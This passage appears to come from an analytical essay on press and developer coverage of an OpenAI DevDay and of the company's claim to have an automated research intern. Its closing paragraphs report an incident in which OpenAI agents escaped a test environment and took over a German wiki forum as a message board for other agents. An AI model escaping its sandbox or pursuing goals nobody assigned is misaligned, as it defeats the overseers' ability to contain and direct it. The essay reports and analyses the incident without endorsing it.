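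Huamani's omission is more informative, because she quotes Altman's closing remarks and so very likely heard the part about the intern. She may have left it out because she thought it was old news, since OpenAI had announced it 23 days earlier, or too technical for a general audience, and neither reason would mean she doubted it.

OpenAI's own recap of the day also concentrated on products. The company described it as covering "everything we announced" and sorted it under five headings: new ways to work with AI, tools for developers, plugins, collaboration and subscriptions. None of the headings is about research. This is consistent with OpenAI seeing the intern claim as a progress report on a goal it had already announced. A reporter who planned an article from the recap would have had little reason to include the claim.

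The harshest verdict on the event was Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up*, in The Information. She had followed the research goal since the day after OpenAI set it. "Catch-up" is a fair description of at least two of the main products. According to Jewiss, SpaceXAI had released its always-on agents on August 11 and Meta had released Muse on September 8, so OpenAI came third, three weeks after Meta. Shipper describes the Decisions API as OpenAI's answer to Jev, an already popular model from a smaller company. But OpenAI could be late with consumer agents and still be early in automating its own research, so being behind on products is little evidence about whether it has an AI research intern.

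### Whether Altman avoided the subject of security

The Associated Press criticized Altman in its headline for avoiding mention of security concerns at the conference. In the article, Huamani wrote more specifically that Altman avoided any reference to security concerns "around the company's most advanced models" and didn't address the model OpenAI had withheld the day before.

Altman did address safety, though the headline could be read as claiming he ignored it altogether. On stage he called GPT-6 Astra OpenAI's best-aligned model, and the Chinese account by 赛博禅心 also describes safeguards built into Dots. Users can limit which apps a Dot may open and how it uses a computer, and can write instructions for different kinds of action. The account mixes Altman's remarks with details from OpenAI's written material, so it isn't clear whether he described all of these safeguards himself.

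According to Jewiss's more detailed account of the controls, users can allow an action, require approval for it or block it, and must handle some sensitive tasks, such as changing a password, themselves. He also notes that these safeguards arrived two months after the Hugging Face incident. No report describes Altman making that connection on stage.

None of this answers Huamani's narrower point. A company can describe the safeguards on one product without mentioning safety problems with another. The controls on Dots protect customers from an agent that oversteps, whereas OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about a different, unreleased model. The controls are also irrelevant to the intern.

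"Best-aligned" compares Astra only with OpenAI's other models, all of which could have serious problems. Altman was repeating the company's marketing, which had already introduced Astra as its most intelligent and well-aligned model so far. Still, a listener who knew about the previous day's announcement might have taken the remark as an indirect reference to it, because Altman was praising the alignment of the model that OpenAI had decided to keep selling.

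OpenAI did announce security-related products that day. Codex Security Cloud scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and prepares fixes, and Private Intelligence lets OpenAI run safety checks without storing a customer's content. Both protect customers' software and data, which is a different problem from controlling OpenAI's own agents. Scribner also reports that Altman hinted at an agent safety platform like one Nvidia had just launched, but doesn't make clear whether Altman did so on stage.

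Huamani doesn't mention that Altman had discussed the withheld model on CNBC before the keynote. Her report is about what he said at the conference, so the omission doesn't make it inaccurate, but readers could think he had refused to discuss the model at all. He had answered questions about the decision that same day and could have repeated one sentence of his answer to the developers, so he probably chose not to rather than forgot. Executives rarely dwell on canceled products at a launch, but some of the developers might have been planning to build on this one.

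The narrower criticism is therefore sound, but the headline is stronger than the evidence supports. Huamani could have made a stronger case by including the intern, because Altman apparently announced it without mentioning OpenAI's own safety warning, a more serious omission than leaving a canceled model out of a product presentation.

### What else was competing for attention

Altman's two sentences about the intern competed for attention with a large number of product launches. Shipper, who has attended every DevDay since the first in 2023, wrote that "the number of releases is itself part of the story." By his unofficial count, this DevDay had far more new products than any other. A reporter trying to explain 20 products in an hour has little time to find out what "research intern" means, though the term needs more explanation than most of the products.

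A bigger AI story also took place in Washington that day. Huamani reports that President Donald Trump met industry leaders at the White House. Altman missed the meeting because of the conference, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attended. So did Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Satya Nadella, along with senior officials and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Many people in Silicon Valley had been asking the government to help set limits on AI, but Trump had resisted greater oversight.

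The White House meeting was relevant to the intern because OpenAI wants a law that makes companies track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. On September 29, its president was meeting the people who could write such a law while its chief executive was telling developers about the company's progress. Huamani doesn't report whether the meeting covered automated research.

The withheld model took up much of the remaining attention. It gave reporters a conflict to write about, between OpenAI's researchers and a finished product, and it fitted a run of other safety news. Scribner linked to an Axios report from three days earlier that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Business reporters also had other news to cover. Palazzolo's newsletter begins by describing Anthropic's filing to go public and OpenAI's plan to raise $30 billion, at a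 valuation of about $1.4 trillion, as distractions from the conference.

The withheld model and the intern both concerned how fast OpenAI should develop its most capable systems. Constantin covered them in separate sections of one article, without connecting them.

### What developers wrote about

Altman began the keynote by telling developers that OpenAI had tried to read all of the several thousand requests they had posted on Twitter over the past year. According to 赛博禅心, a wall of these posts filled the screen, and he listed three Codex requests that OpenAI had granted. Developers who post such requests want better tools for their own work, and how OpenAI's researchers work affects them only later, through the models the company releases.

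Shipper's review is the most detailed reaction from someone who had already used the products. He thought the Decisions API might be the most important launch and could "reshape the whole ecosystem", depending on its price. In his early tests it beat Jev on speed and accuracy a few times but trailed on his company's broader evaluations. He found Space better than Dots and was happy to drop his old document editor for it. With Dots, he and his agent both got confused about which computer the agent was supposed to be working on.

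He also wrote, without mentioning the intern, that OpenAI can ship faster than ever with coding agents, but that adding so much at once risks losing the simplicity that made Codex good. If he is right, the agents are speeding up OpenAI's product work, and the company is releasing products before they're finished. His account is some outside evidence that the agents save labor, but it is weak evidence about research, because companies save up launches for their annual conferences and a new document editor doesn't require any discovery about AI.

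On his way to the keynote, Willison tried to use Codex in the cloud from his phone to build a system for adding photos to his live blog. He ran into a small problem and switched to Claude Code, a competing product from Anthropic. This is one anecdote, but it concerns the kind of work OpenAI was about to promote, and Willison had no obvious reason to be hostile, since OpenAI had given him a free ticket and a seat in the area for creators.

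A Japanese attendee known as null-sensei, a former Meta engineer attending for the second year running, was more enthusiastic. The headline of his DeveloperZine interview, *「AIで秘書を誰でも持てる時代に」*, expresses the hope that, with Dots, anyone will be able to have an AI secretary. The introduction also highlights GPT-6.1 Sol and Ultrafast, which would interest someone like him who spends his time trying out AI tools.

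Price also affected opinions of Dots. Jewiss pointed out that a customer needed ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan or a premium business plan to get a Dot, and that the $100 Pro plan didn't include one. Meta offered a free version of Muse and paid plans at $20 and $100. None of these opinions should count as a verdict on Altman's research claim, because a developer could like or dislike Dots whether or not they believed that OpenAI has a research intern.

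These are a few of the 2,500 developers in the audience, and their interest in products doesn't show what they thought of the intern. Someone who wrote only about Dots might have accepted the claim without question, thought it too vague to discuss, or read about it three weeks earlier. App developers also aren't especially well placed to judge the claim, because they can tell whether a coding agent works on their own code but can't see the experiments inside OpenAI that the claim is about.

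Developers' responses to the September 6 post are more informative. Willison and a Korean forum for AI developers both closely studied its chart of spending on agents. The post gave them data to respond to, whereas Altman and Patwardhan gave the DevDay audience only a few sentences.

### Closer reading of the September 6 post

OpenAI published the post on the Sunday of a US holiday weekend. No conference or product launch accompanied it, so any article about the post had to focus on the intern claim. The post also included a definition, charts and a list of caveats, which a skeptical writer could compare with each other.

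On the day of the post, Engadget published *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026). The headline attributes the claim to OpenAI. The summary line adds that the company hopes to have "an even better" automated researcher by March 2028. That makes the next goal sound like an upgrade to the intern, but OpenAI plans a system that does a different and much harder job.

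Headlines differed widely on how important the news was. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026), published by the security site Help Net Security, emphasized where the work was heading. Three days later, Cawley's TechRadar headline described the intern's work as "menial tasks", with the line "This intern cannot make coffee" below it. Pogorelec's framing is closer to OpenAI's post, which discusses recursive self-improvement at length, but a reader might overestimate the company's progress toward it. "Menial" is wrong for work that would take a skilled researcher several days, though the coffee joke does convey that people still assign the work, which is easy to miss in Pogorelec's headline.

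Other outlets, such as Fortune, got the numbers wrong. A longer source let careful writers report more detail, but it also made careless misreadings more likely.

Gear Live published the most critical response, an article best known for its complaint that OpenAI had graded its own work. The article also pointed out the limits in OpenAI's definition, which Constantin did not mention in the passage on the intern three weeks later.

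Gear Live also connected the intern to news from the week before the post, when OpenAI confirmed that some of its agents had escaped a test environment, taken over an obscure German wiki forum and used it as a message board for other agents. The company called this "an instance of misalignment" and declined to call it a security breach. Ammon News (2026), a Jordanian site that ran an article under the same headline as Chen's, opened by noting that OpenAI had announced the intern a day after acknowledging the incident.

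Gear Live found it awkward that OpenAI had, within a few days, described its agents as able to do a skilled researcher's work and able to get out of a sandbox, and that both accounts relied on the company's own information. The sandbox admission is more credible, because OpenAI had an obvious reason to announce a success on schedule and very little reason to invent an episode that made it look careless.

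The two accounts are also more compatible than Gear Live suggests, because an agent has to be fairly capable to escape from a test environment. The wiki incident calls into question the part of OpenAI's definition that says the intern works "under human direction". The agents on the German forum were pursuing something no one at OpenAI had asked for, and a human intern who did that would be in trouble even if their experiments were good.
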